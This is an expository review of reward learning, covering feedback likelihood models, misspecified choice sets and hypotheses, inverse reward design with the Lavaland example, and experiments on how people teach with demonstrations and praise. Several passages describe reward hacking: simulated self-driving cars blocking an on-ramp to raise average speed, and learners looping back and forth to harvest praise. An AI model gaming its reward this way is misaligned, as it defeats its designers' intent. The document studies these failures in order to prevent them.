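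The independence assumption is reasonable when the learner decides which type of feedback to request, because the person considers only one type at a time. It fails when several types are available at once, because choosing one also means not choosing the others. It can also fail when two pieces of feedback share a cause. If a barking dog startles the owner into pressing the switch twice, the second press adds no information about the route, but multiplying the likelihoods would raise the probability of A from 0.77 to 0.91.

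A learner that can request feedback can also choose the type it expects to be most informative. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were best at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for settling details.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to larger problems. It trains a single model on comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops by multiplying a separate likelihood for each. The model treats a stop as more likely as the robot's recent mistakes add up, so the timing of a stop also carries information. Combining all four types gave the best or nearly the best results in four of six simulated environments, but some of this advantage came from having more feedback. With the total amount fixed, a single informative type often did better than a mixture in the small grid environments, although mixtures held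 up well in the larger control tasks.

Baur and colleagues also tested models that were wrong about one type of feedback. In two grid environments, the combined model kept at least 90% of its performance when it was wrong about comparisons, ratings or stops, while models that relied only on the misjudged type kept between 10% and 79%. But when the demonstrator was less reliable than the combined model assumed, the model kept only 38% of its performance in one grid and 50% in the other. The training data for each grid included one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops, so one misjudged demonstration outweighed hundreds of pieces of feedback that the model had judged correctly. All the feedback in these tests was simulated.

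### When the learner has the wrong options in mind

For most tasks, a computer can't add up the rewards of every trajectory a person could have demonstrated, so researchers have to pick some alternatives to stand in for the rest. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) found in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* that comparing expert demonstrations with random behaviour worked better than comparing them with other imperfect attempts. This may be a good way to train a model, but it isn't a realistic description of the choice the expert faced. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes this kind of model as limited by its assumption of complete information about the available choices.

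Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which alternatives a person considered. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts will conclude that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

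The researchers simulated people demonstrating paths through grids with lava. They varied both the set of paths the person could choose from and the set the robot assumed was available to the person. They measured regret, here the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options, so negative regret means the robot's mistake about those options helped. The "best path" in the table is the best one in either set.

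| Robot's list compared with the person's | Could the person choose the best path? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person didn't have | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, since many mistakes didn't change what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst being 24.7. In these cases, the person had only bad paths to choose from and took the least bad one. The robot's list of options left out the even worse path that the person had rejected and included better ones that the person didn't have. The chosen path therefore looked like the worst available, and the robot inferred that the person wanted long routes through lava when they wanted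 the opposite.

The averages in the first two rows are near zero because a mistaken list can make a robot more confident in the right reward function as well as in the wrong one. Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected regret is exactly zero if the person would give the same signal from either list and each mismatch is as likely as its reverse. Swapping the two lists then turns every loss into an equal gain. Real mismatches are unlikely to balance like this, because people tend to overlook the same kinds of options.

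Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a longer list, which makes the disastrous mismatch less likely. Longer lists tended to leave the robot underconfident, while shorter ones tended to make it overconfident. In the pond example, a robot that wrongly thinks its owner could have steered gives A a probability of 0.58 when it should give it 0.77.

But a longer list can mislead the robot. The robot in the peanut example went wrong because its list included a packet that the shopper hadn't seen. In another of the paper's simulations, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, perhaps because "goal" suggests an ending. The robot also considered paths that stopped elsewhere. The best path avoided the lava and never reached the goal, but the person hadn't considered it and demonstrated a long path through some lava instead. This left the robot with a regret of 0.666. The learner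 needs to know which options people notice as well as which ones are physically possible.

### Corrections that no hypothesis explains

A robot can also misinterpret feedback because its list of things the person might want is incomplete. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a woman who pushes a robot arm away because it is too close to her. The robot doesn't represent its distance from people, but it tracks its distance from the table, which the push also changes, so it concludes that she wants it closer to the table. Bayes' rule can't prevent this, because it only divides belief among the hypotheses the robot already has.

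Their remedy is to check whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change that the robot noticed. If she had wanted the arm nearer the table, she would have pushed it straight down. The robot calculates the easiest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about, and uses the difference in effort to estimate β:

estimated β = number of joints / (2 × (effort of the actual push − effort of the easiest push))

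Effort is the squared size of the push. If an arm has seven joints and an effort of 1 would have been enough, a push with an effort of 1.1 gives an estimate of 35, and a push with an effort of 3 gives 1.75. The lower estimate suggests that the person was trying to do something else. The robot uses examples labelled by the researchers to turn the estimate into a probability that the correction concerned something the robot knows about. The lower this probability, the less the robot learns from the push, and at zero it learns nothing.

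Bobu and colleagues tried this with 12 people who corrected a robot arm carrying a cup. When the robot's model included the feature they were correcting, the new method did about as well as ordinary learning. When it didn't, the new method had significantly lower regret, and participants reported less unwanted learning. The study was small, and ten of the participants had technical backgrounds.

Learning less from a puzzling correction limits the damage, but the robot still doesn't find out what the person wanted. *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) suggests that the robot could stop and ask when a mistake would be serious. The paper also identifies a deeper problem. A wrong hypothesis may explain the correction well, so that the robot has no reason to doubt it. This becomes more likely as robots consider a wider range of hypotheses,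 although a single wrong hypothesis is less likely to explain a varied set of corrections.

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, address this problem by giving people another way to correct the robot. If a laptop and a cup stand side by side, a person who pushes the arm away from one also pushes it away from the other. Their system instead replays the robot's motion unchanged in a virtual scene while the person moves the objects until the motion is acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the laptop must have been the problem. In a test with this layout, none of their models could learn from pushes alone that the robot should avoid the laptop and not the cup, but one learned it from the edited scenes. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, and they plan a user study of how people choose between moving the robot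 and moving the objects.

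## Reading a written reward function as evidence of intent

Engineers often specify a robot's goal by writing a reward function, which the robot then maximises exactly as written. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that the robot should treat the function as one more piece of evidence about what its designers want. Designers write the function with certain environments in mind and check that it produces good behaviour there, so it is good evidence of what they want in those environments but weak evidence of what they want elsewhere.

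The written function is called a proxy reward because it stands in for the true reward, which the designer knows only implicitly. Inverse reward design is the problem of inferring the true reward from the proxy and the environment it was written for.

### Maximising the function as written

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a highway simulation in which a designer wants self-driving cars to improve the flow of traffic. The proxy reward function rewards average speed. The trained cars block an on-ramp so that other vehicles can't join the highway, which earns a high reward but defeats the designer's purpose.

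Suppose the designer had tested the function only on a road without an on-ramp. If rewarding speed and rewarding flow led to the same driving there, the designer's choice of speed would be no evidence against flow as the intended goal. A learner with information about the test road could still treat both goals as possible when it first encountered an on-ramp.

Choosing the function by computer search doesn't remove the problem. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a search selected a reward function using training tasks, but learning collapsed when the researchers added a free reset action.

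### A model of the designer

Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write functions that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(proxy | true reward) = exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training) / Z(true reward)

Z is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. The designer's choice is again modeled as Boltzmann-rational, with reward functions as the options. As with any other signal, the learner multiplies this likelihood by its prior for each candidate true reward and normalizes to get its posterior.

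Two proxies that produce the same behaviour in training are equally likely under this model, so the learner uses only the behaviour that the written numbers lead to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the designer to the speaker in pragmatic models of language.

### The lava example

In the paper's main example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't consider that the robot might come across lava. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

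Each step on dirt is worth −1. The robot assigns equal probability to a step on grass being worth −1 or −3, and to a step on lava being worth −10, 0 or +10. In training, it can reach the target by four steps on dirt or two on grass. Alice writes a reward function that gives dirt −1 and grass −3. She leaves out lava, which therefore gets 0. The robot takes the dirt path.

Alice could have written six functions, one for each pairing of a grass cost with a lava value. Three of them send the robot over dirt and three over grass. With a β of 1:

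P(Alice's function | grass costs 3) = exp(−4) / (3 × exp(−4) + 3 × exp(−6)) = 0.29

P(Alice's function | grass costs 1) = exp(−4) / (3 × exp(−4) + 3 × exp(−2)) = 0.04

The robot's probability that grass carries a penalty of 3 rises from 0.5 to 0.88. But these likelihoods don't depend on lava's reward, because no training route crosses lava. So each possible lava reward keeps its probability of one third, even though Alice's function sets lava's reward to 0.

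The robot then reaches a place where it can take either a shortcut of one dirt step and one lava step or a detour of four dirt steps.

| True value of lava | Probability | Reward for the shortcut | Reward for the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1/3 | −11 | −4 |
| 0 | 1/3 | −1 | −4 |
| +10 | 1/3 | 9 | −4 |

A literal robot values the shortcut at −1 and drives into the lava. A robot that maximises expected reward under the posterior does the same, because the shortcut's average reward is also −1. Uncertainty protects the robot only if it plans with that uncertainty in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a risk-averse planner, which picks the detour because it has the best worst case.

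Worst-case planning depends on which behaviour is scored as zero. If we measure every reward relative to the shortcut, the shortcut scores 0 under every hypothesis, while the detour scores 7, −3 or −13, depending on the hypothesis. The detour's worst case is now lower than the shortcut's, so the same cautious robot crosses the lava. The researchers tried three reference points, and the average behaviour in training worked best. In this example, that behaviour is the four-step dirt path, and measuring rewards relative to it makes the robot take the detour again.

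### Approximating the posterior

The normalising term Z is hard to compute because each part of the sum requires the learner to work out how a robot would behave under a different reward function. Each part is therefore a planning problem, and there are infinitely many such problems if the weights can take any value. The learner can't drop Z, because it differs between hypotheses. In the lava example, the dirt path has a reward of −4 whether the penalty for grass is 1 or 3, so only Z distinguishes the two hypotheses.

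Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One samples a limited number of reward functions, plans for each and adds up the results. The other replaces the sum over reward functions with a sum over the routes the robot could take. The second approximation turns the problem into learning from demonstrations. The learner works out what the proxy would make it do in training, then treats that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times.

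### Experiments in Lavaland

The researchers tested the method on simulated grids. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured how often the robot entered lava in four versions of the problem:

| What the robot could detect | Why the proxy might fail |
|---|---|
| The type of terrain, including lava | The designer had not considered lava |
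| Readings from two sensors that agreed in training | Lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
| 50 raw measurements of each cell | A linear reward model, fitted to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target, gave lava an arbitrary value |
| The output of a terrain classifier | The classifier had no category for lava and could label it as the target |

In the first three versions, robots using inverse reward design and risk-averse planning avoided lava more reliably than the literal robot. The classifier version was much harder for every method, because the classifier could discard the signs of unfamiliar terrain before the robot evaluated the terrain.

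No human designers took part in these tests. The researchers also chose the planner's settings in a preliminary comparison on the first two versions, which may favour the method on those two.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) tested reward design with people in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. Thirty participants adjusted sliders to make a simulated robot follow given routes through five grid maps, and another 60 did a similar task with a robot arm working near a person and a vase. In the grid study, treating a function designed for all five maps as evidence of the designer's intent, rather than as the goal itself, lowered regret on 100 new maps. Regret was lower still when people designed a separate function for each map and the learner combined them. Across both studies, designing separate functions took 51% less time than designing a single function for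 all environments, and led to 70% less regret than following that single function literally.

These robots maximised expected reward, so the gains came from better estimates of what people wanted, not from caution. The researchers also showed participants the behaviour to aim for, so participants had an easier task than deciding what a robot should do.

### When caution becomes paralysis

A robot that avoids all unfamiliar terrain will avoid good things too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their planner would avoid a giant pot of gold. If the planner's reference point is its starting state, it will also tend to stay there when it is very uncertain.

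One reply is to make the robot less cautious without ignoring risk altogether. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a formula for training language models that can also be applied to the lava example. In its pessimistic form, with c setting the degree of caution, it is:

effective reward = −c × log(average of exp(−reward / c))

When c is 1, the shortcut is worth −9.9, close to its worst case. When c is 10, it is worth −4.1, slightly less than the detour. When c is 100, it is worth −1.3, so the robot takes it. Someone still has to choose c, and the right choice depends on how bad the unknown terrain could be.

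*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) suggests that a robot should start on useful plans and pause only before an action that would prevent it from pursuing a goal it might later learn about. For example, a household robot can bake a cake before it knows what colour its owner wants the walls.

The robot can also ask the designer to choose between reward functions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a woman who adjusts a flight-booking assistant until it picks a $7 nonstop flight, but forgets to penalise overnight flights. The assistant can offer her two reward functions, one that would choose an $8 daytime flight and another that would choose a $6 overnight flight. Her answer shows how much she dislikes flying overnight. In simulations, as few as five questions with small sets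 of options like this led to better choices than ordinary inverse reward design.

This wouldn't help with lava, because Mindermann and colleagues' method can't infer the value of a feature that is absent from training. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the learner therefore proposes new environments. Fourteen robotics experts designed reward functions for a simulated car over four rounds. Environments chosen to be informative led to fewer violations, such as collisions, than random or obviously difficult ones. However, the learner can only propose environments that its simulator can produce, so someone still has to add lava to the simulator.

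### When the designer meant it everywhere

Ratner and colleagues describe the designer's goal as a function that works in any environment the robot might encounter. If Alice knows that her robot is heatproof and gives lava a weight of 0 on purpose, inverse reward design would ignore that decision and send the robot on pointless detours.

The model can account for this if the learner knows which environments Alice considered. Suppose she had also tested her function on the map with the shortcut, watched the robot cross the lava and left the function unchanged. The probability that lava is worth −10 would then fall from a third to about 0.1%. But if the learner wrongly believes that she ran this test, it will become just as confident that lava is safe. The learner therefore needs an accurate record of what the designer tested or had in mind, which doesn't normally come with a reward function.

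### When the designer model is wrong

The highway example shows a more basic problem, because in the actual benchmark the on-ramp is part of the environment the function was meant for, and the function still produces bad driving there. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that their test environments violate the assumption that the proxy leads to near-optimal behaviour. A learner that made this assumption would take the blocked ramp as evidence of what the designer wanted.

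Their alternative keeps the written function and learns a correction to it. People compare the behaviour it produces with that of a reference system, and where their preferences contradict the function, the method mainly lowers the reward for the behaviour they rejected. The method instead assumes that designers usually go wrong by rewarding bad behaviour too highly, but relaxes this assumption as comparisons accumulate. It matched or beat the alternatives in all four simulated tasks, including the highway, although the preferences were simulated too.

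Designers can also be wrong about the world. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, imagine a supervisor who has confused a switch that leads to a safe state with one that leads to an unsafe state. Any reward function that looks right to the supervisor will make the robot press the wrong switch, so no single "true" reward fits both the supervisor's beliefs and reality. Their learner instead infers which states the person expects the robot to reach or avoid, and asks the person when it can't satisfy all the possibilities. On their grid problems, it averaged between 1.4 and 14.3 questions, depending on the problem.

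A version of inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average in the same problems. This result is weak evidence against the original method, because Mechergui and Sreedharan replaced the Bayesian inference with fixed high and low rewards. They also note that people write strategies as well as goals into reward functions. Inverse reward design can handle this if the strategy leads to good behaviour in training, since it doesn't take the individual weights literally.

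### Learned reward models and written specifications

Language-model developers often train a reward model to score answers, and it can be as unreliable on unusual answers as Alice's function is on lava. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) addresses this for systems that generate several answers and select the best. It trains a second model on typical answers and uses that model's prediction error to identify unfamiliar ones, which the system then avoids. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against a set of plausible proxies instead of just one. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies where to collect more accurate labels, since an automated judge's scores can match the true reward on typical answers but be too high on a few rare ones.

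Like inverse reward design, these methods are cautious, but they base that caution on which answers the reward model was trained on or on how far a proxy might differ from the true reward. They don't infer why a designer chose a particular function.

Specifications raise the same question of intent. In *Seeking Specifications* (2025), the language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote formal specifications for existing programs. When given a faulty program for detecting palindromes, it recognised what the program was supposed to do but specified what the code did. It specified the intended behaviour only after the researchers told it that the code might contain bugs and that intent took priority.

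*From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) tested language models on engineering briefs, some of which left out a fact that would change the design. When one model couldn't ask questions, five of its six errors were guesses about the missing fact, and all six faulty specifications passed the automatic checks. When it could ask questions, it did so on all seven incomplete briefs.

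## How people demonstrate and reward when they are teaching

Alice wrote her reward function to get good behaviour on her own test maps, not to teach the robot about lava. People who know that a learner is watching may behave differently. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. A cook who is just making dinner works as efficiently as they safely can, but if a complete beginner is watching, they might make a point of washing their hands thoroughly so that the beginner learns to keep raw meat away from other food.

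A pragmatic learner can rely on this only if people teach that way. Psychologists have used small computer games to test whether they do, first for demonstrations and then for praise and punishment.

### Showing which tiles are safe

In the main game, Ho and colleagues asked people to move a blue circle across a grid to a yellow goal worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe, meaning they didn't change the score. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or dangerous, and dangerous tiles took away 2 points. That makes eight possible reward functions, and each participant played one round with each.

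The researchers told all participants which colours were safe and paid them for the points they won. They told only half the participants that a learner would watch their moves without seeing the points, then have to apply the lesson to a different grid. Any points the learner won would count towards the participant's bonus. Changing the grid gave participants a reason to teach the colours, because a learner facing the same grid could just copy the route.

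The analysis covered 58 people, 29 in each group:

| Average | Just playing | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after first reaching one | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

People who were just playing took efficient routes. Those who were teaching passed through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. Both groups won about the same number of points. The game didn't penalize extra moves, so the result doesn't show how much people would sacrifice to teach.

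In a simpler game with three possible goals, reaching a goal was enough to reveal which one the person wanted. Even so, people who were teaching more often took a route that ruled out the other goals early. They did this in 1.82 of three rounds on average, compared with 1.05 for people who weren't teaching. More of them also zigzagged on the way to one goal, which the researchers' model hadn't predicted.

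### A bonus for changing the learner's beliefs

In that first model, the demonstrator picks a route according to how strongly it would convince the learner of the true reward function, and largely ignores what the route costs. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, replaced it with a model that weighs the two against each other at every move:

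teaching reward = task reward + κ × (learner's belief in the truth after the move − learner's belief in the truth before it)

The learner's belief in the truth is the probability it assigns to the true reward function. The demonstrator predicts this belief by imagining a literal observer, who uses Bayes' rule and assumes the demonstrator is just doing the task. The demonstrator then plans ahead, considering both where each move leads on the grid and what the observer will believe afterwards.

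The number κ (kappa) sets how many points the demonstrator would give up to change the learner's mind. When κ is zero, the demonstrator is a literal human who just plays the game. As κ grows, the demonstrator accepts longer or lower-scoring routes if they are more informative.

Suppose the learner gives orange an even chance of being safe. These numbers are invented. The direct route over white tiles earns 10 points, while a detour over an orange tile earns 9 if orange is safe and 7 if it is dangerous. With a β of 1, a literal human would take the detour 27% of the time if orange were safe and 5% of the time if it were dangerous. An observer who sees the detour should therefore raise the probability that orange is safe to 0.85. One who sees the direct route should lower it to 0.43. If orange is in fact safe, the routes are worth:

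| Route | Observer's belief that orange is safe | Value if κ is 0 | Value if κ is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.43 | 10 | 9.67 |
| Detour | 0.85 | 9 | 10.75 |

The detour becomes the better choice once κ exceeds about 2.4. If orange is dangerous, a larger κ makes the detour an even worse choice, because taking it would both lose points and mislead the observer.

The model can also explain the loops. A second pass over a safe tile is further evidence that the person doesn't mind stepping there, so it earns another bonus. But each pass adds less as the observer becomes surer. If we ignore the model's discount for later moves, the bonuses in a round add up to κ times the total change in the observer's belief in the true reward function. If the observer starts with eight equally likely reward functions, that belief can rise by at most 7/8, so a demonstrator with a κ of 10 can earn no more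 than 8.75 points by teaching, however long they loop.

Ho and colleagues fitted the model to the earlier data. For seven of the eight reward functions, it explained the teaching group's moves significantly better than a model without teaching. In the other group, it did so for one reward function, which could easily happen by chance in eight tests.

### What learners get from a lesson

Ho and colleagues then showed all 464 recorded demonstrations to new participants. Each person watched one demonstration and judged whether each colour was safe. Half also learned that the demonstrator knew someone was watching and was trying to show them the colours.

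Observers' odds of answering correctly were 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had really been teaching. Telling observers that the demonstrator was teaching, whether or not that was true, multiplied the odds by only 1.14. For an observer who would otherwise be right 75% of the time, real teaching would raise accuracy to about 82%, and being told about teaching would raise it to about 77%. So most of the benefit came from what the teacher did, and observers could get it without knowing that anyone was teaching.

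The same seems to hold for machines. In the 2016 study, a standard algorithm recovered the reward functions more accurately from lessons than from ordinary play, even though it assumes people are just doing the task. Milli and Dragan later used the 2016 demonstrations to test whether a learner does even better when it assumes it is being taught.

A second game gives stronger evidence that teachers think about how a learner will interpret their actions. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) gave 80 people a grid with red tiles, which lost the player 10 points, and green "jumper" tiles. Strong jumpers carried the player two tiles forward three times in four and weak ones one time in four, so a player trying to jump over a red tile would usually clear it with a strong jumper and land on it with a weak one.

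Participants who were teaching used the jumpers more often, and a larger share of their jumps risked landing on red. They could have jumped where it was safe if they had expected the learner only to count how often the jumps worked. But a learner can infer more from a risky jump, even a failed one, because nobody would try it without expecting the jumper to be strong. Observers who watched these lessons had 2.31 times the odds of identifying the jumpers correctly. Telling them that the demonstrator was teaching made no detectable difference this time.

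Ho and colleagues describe an earlier study in which an experimenter placed a wooden block on some paperclips, which stuck to it. Four-year-olds later tried harder to pick up paperclips with similar blocks if the experimenter had first said "Look, watch this" than if the experimenter had placed the block deliberately without addressing them. Three-year-olds didn't show this pattern.

### How praise can lead a learner in circles

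People can also teach by reacting to what a learner does. The obvious way to build a machine that learns from praise, which is to treat the praise as a reward and maximise the total, can go wrong. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a dog owner who wants their dog, Fido, to follow a garden path to the house. The owner gives Fido a biscuit for every step in the right direction. If Fido just wants biscuits, he can keep earning them by walking back and forth along the path and never going in.

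Suppose Fido is standing just outside the door of the house. Each step towards the house earns him 1 unit of praise, including the step through the door, which ends the exercise. Steps away from it earn nothing. Each step of delay reduces the value of praise to him by 10%.

1. If he goes in, he earns 1 and the praise stops.
2. If he steps back, he earns nothing now, but his next step forward earns praise worth 0.9.
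3. He can then step back and forward again for another 0.73, and so on. The whole series is worth about 4.7.

Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle. Mild scolding doesn't remove it. If each step back carries a penalty of 0.5, the loop is still worth 2.1, and the penalty has to exceed 0.71 before going in becomes the better choice. The owner could instead praise Fido only when he reaches the house, but then Fido would get no guidance along the way.

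A learner that treats praise as a message uses it to work out which action the owner considers right in each place. Suppose it assumes that people praise right steps 90% of the time and wrong steps 10% of the time. If it starts with even odds, one piece of praise for stepping forward raises the probability that forward is right at that spot to 90%, and a second raises it to 99%. Once praise has taught it that going through the door is right, it does so rather than going back for more praise, because it isn't trying to accumulate praise.

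### People praise as if they were sending a message

Ho and colleagues tested which kind of learner people's feedback suits. In their game, a virtual dog had to follow a path along two sides of a three-by-three yard and stay out of the garden. In the first experiment, 39 people each watched 24 different dogs, one move per dog. They responded using a slider that ran from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with scolding, nothing and praise in between. The researchers scored these responses from −1 to 1.

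The participants also said which sequences of feedback a dog would prefer to no feedback. For example, 25 of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by two rounds of praise to no feedback. By their own answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would want to repeat. A six-step circuit through the garden and back to the start earned an average of +1.20.

The results were nearly the same when the researchers reran the experiment using only feedback like a shock or a biscuit, which might seem more like an incentive, or only praise and scolding, which might seem more like a message. Loops came from 36 of 40 people in one version and 35 of 40 in the other.

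Ho and colleagues tested whether teachers start with generous praise and remove the loops later. They had people train a single dog that improved on a fixed schedule, regardless of feedback. After two perfect days, the six-step circuit still earned +0.67. In a longer version with seven perfect days, it earned +0.19, which wasn't significantly different from zero. Teachers had cut back on praise, but they still praised each correct step along the path.

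In the last set of experiments, 540 people trained dogs or a virtual four-year-old that actually learned from them. Four of the six learning algorithms maximised reward, and two treated feedback as a message. All six learned to stay on the path, but people taught the whole task much more successfully to the latter two, while the others kept going back for more praise.

The task itself wasn't too hard for the reward maximisers, since simulated teachers that rewarded them mainly for reaching the house could train all six algorithms. Human teachers didn't reduce their praise for learners that were exploiting it. The algorithms best at maximising reward tended to be the hardest for people to train.

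Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards to communicate. Another explanation is that people intend rewards as incentives but design them badly. This is hard to rule out from their feedback alone, although many people kept the same strategy after watching it fail. *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?* also supports the communication explanation, with evidence that people expect punishments that convey a message but impose no cost to work as well as costly ones, and sometimes prefer them. Either way, a machine that maximises the total praise a person gives it is likely to learn the wrong thing.

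### Why praise fades

A learner that treats praise as a message still needs to know what the message is about. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho et al., 2017) showed that people's praise and punishment depend on what the learner did before, not just on whether its current action is right.

In one experiment, people trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green tiles, an "alright" dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. Each participant watched one kind of dog for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the roundabout route. Participants tended to praise the first step of that route if they saw it as an improvement and to punish it otherwise. On a scale from −50 to 50, their average response to that step was +9.8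 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback follows the advantage of an action, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

advantage = value of the action − average value of what the learner would normally do there

Suppose a learner can choose between a bad action worth 0, a middling one worth 4 and a good one worth 10. Its feedback would then be:

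| What the learner usually does | Feedback for the middling action | Feedback for the good action |
|---|---|---|
| Bad action | +4 | +10 |
| Middling action | 0 | +6 |
| Good action | −6 | 0 |

The last column shows why praise fades. As the learner improves, the gap between the good action and its usual behaviour shrinks. A trainer who compares actions with the learner's usual behaviour can encourage a middling action early on, discourage it later, and stop giving feedback once the learner has mastered the task.

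The experiments only partly fit this formula. The alright dog did exactly what it had done before, so the formula predicts feedback of about zero, but people gave it clearly negative feedback. In Ho and colleagues' longest experiment with a single dog, correct steps still earned an average of about 0.43 out of 1 after a week of perfect behaviour, although the formula predicts no praise by then. People seem to judge whether an action is good as well as whether it is an improvement.

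The formula also requires trainers to know how the learner usually behaves, which they can only estimate by watching it. They seem to estimate it well. In the first of the single-dog experiments, people's ratings of the dog's ability correlated with its true ability at 0.95 on average. Their ratings of its daily improvement were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.44.

### Two ways for a machine to use praise

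An earlier system, TAMER, learns to predict how much praise each action will get and chooses the action with the highest prediction. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), it learned to clear more than 50 lines of Tetris by its third game. TAMER avoids praise loops because it considers only the praise for its next action. Just outside the door, it would compare the praise for going in with the praise for stepping back, and go in. But as Ho and colleagues point out, this also means it can't use what it has learned to plan several steps ahead.

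MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for trainers whose feedback depends on the learner's current behaviour. It adjusts the learner's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation:

change in policy = learning rate × feedback × (direction that makes the action likelier ÷ current probability of the action)

In COACH, positive feedback makes an action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence leaves its probability unchanged. Dividing each update by the action's current probability prevents common actions from getting larger adjustments just because they come up more often. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the updates improve the learner's expected reward until it reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. COACH can also spread feedback over earlier actions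 and allow for the trainer's reaction time.

TAMER and COACH respond differently when a trainer's praise fades. Suppose TAMER predicts 10 units of praise for staying still and 5 for moving forward. If the trainer then gives 1 unit for staying still, the prediction for that action falls towards 1, and the learner may start moving. With COACH, the same reward makes staying still slightly more likely.

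MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure in a wheeled robot. They used many quick rewards to train TAMER to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it moved forward.

COACH learned all five behaviours tested on the robot, such as following the ball, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned three and failed at the two that combined earlier lessons. But the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used the kind of feedback that COACH was designed for, so the experiment demonstrated what COACH can do but did not fairly test how it works with ordinary users. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to learn from raw images in Minecraft.

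Trainers may also follow other rules. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, studied trainers who report the immediate reward, trainers who mark each action right or wrong, and trainers who report the advantage. They found that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy because it gives distant rewards as much weight as immediate ones. Their version corrects this, and they proved it converges with all three kinds of trainer if the feedback is consistent.

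This doesn't remove the danger of praise loops. For trainers who mark actions right or wrong, the proof assumes that a learner that always acts correctly keeps earning praise forever. Fido's praise stops at the door, so a learner that maximises total praise still has a reason to stay outside. Feedback that exactly matched the advantage would prevent this if the steps themselves carried no reward or penalty, because the learner would lose at least as much on each step back as it gained on the next step forward.

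### Differences between teachers

People can teach in very different ways, which averages can hide. When Ho and colleagues sorted their first 39 dog trainers by their patterns of feedback, 15 praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and punished any step into the garden. The remaining eight fell into smaller groups. The 16 may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching the rest, or they may have expected it to distinguish path from garden. A learner that took all praise to mean "that was the right move" would sometimes conclude from these 16 trainers' feedback that it should walk away from the house.

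Demonstrators varied too. Ho and colleagues measured how much better the model with teaching explained each person's moves in the coloured-tile game. A score above about 7.8 would be significant for a single person. The average was 13.5 (standard deviation 8.8) for people who were teaching and 3.5 (standard deviation 4.6) for people who were just playing. The spread among the teachers suggests that some of them moved much like ordinary players despite being asked to teach.

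The teaching tasks in these experiments were also unusually clear. The participants were online workers, typically paid a dollar or two plus a bonus. They knew exactly what the right behaviour was, had only a few tiles to deal with, and were usually told to teach. Someone using a household robot may have only a vague idea of what they want, and may switch between teaching the robot and just trying to get the job done without saying so.

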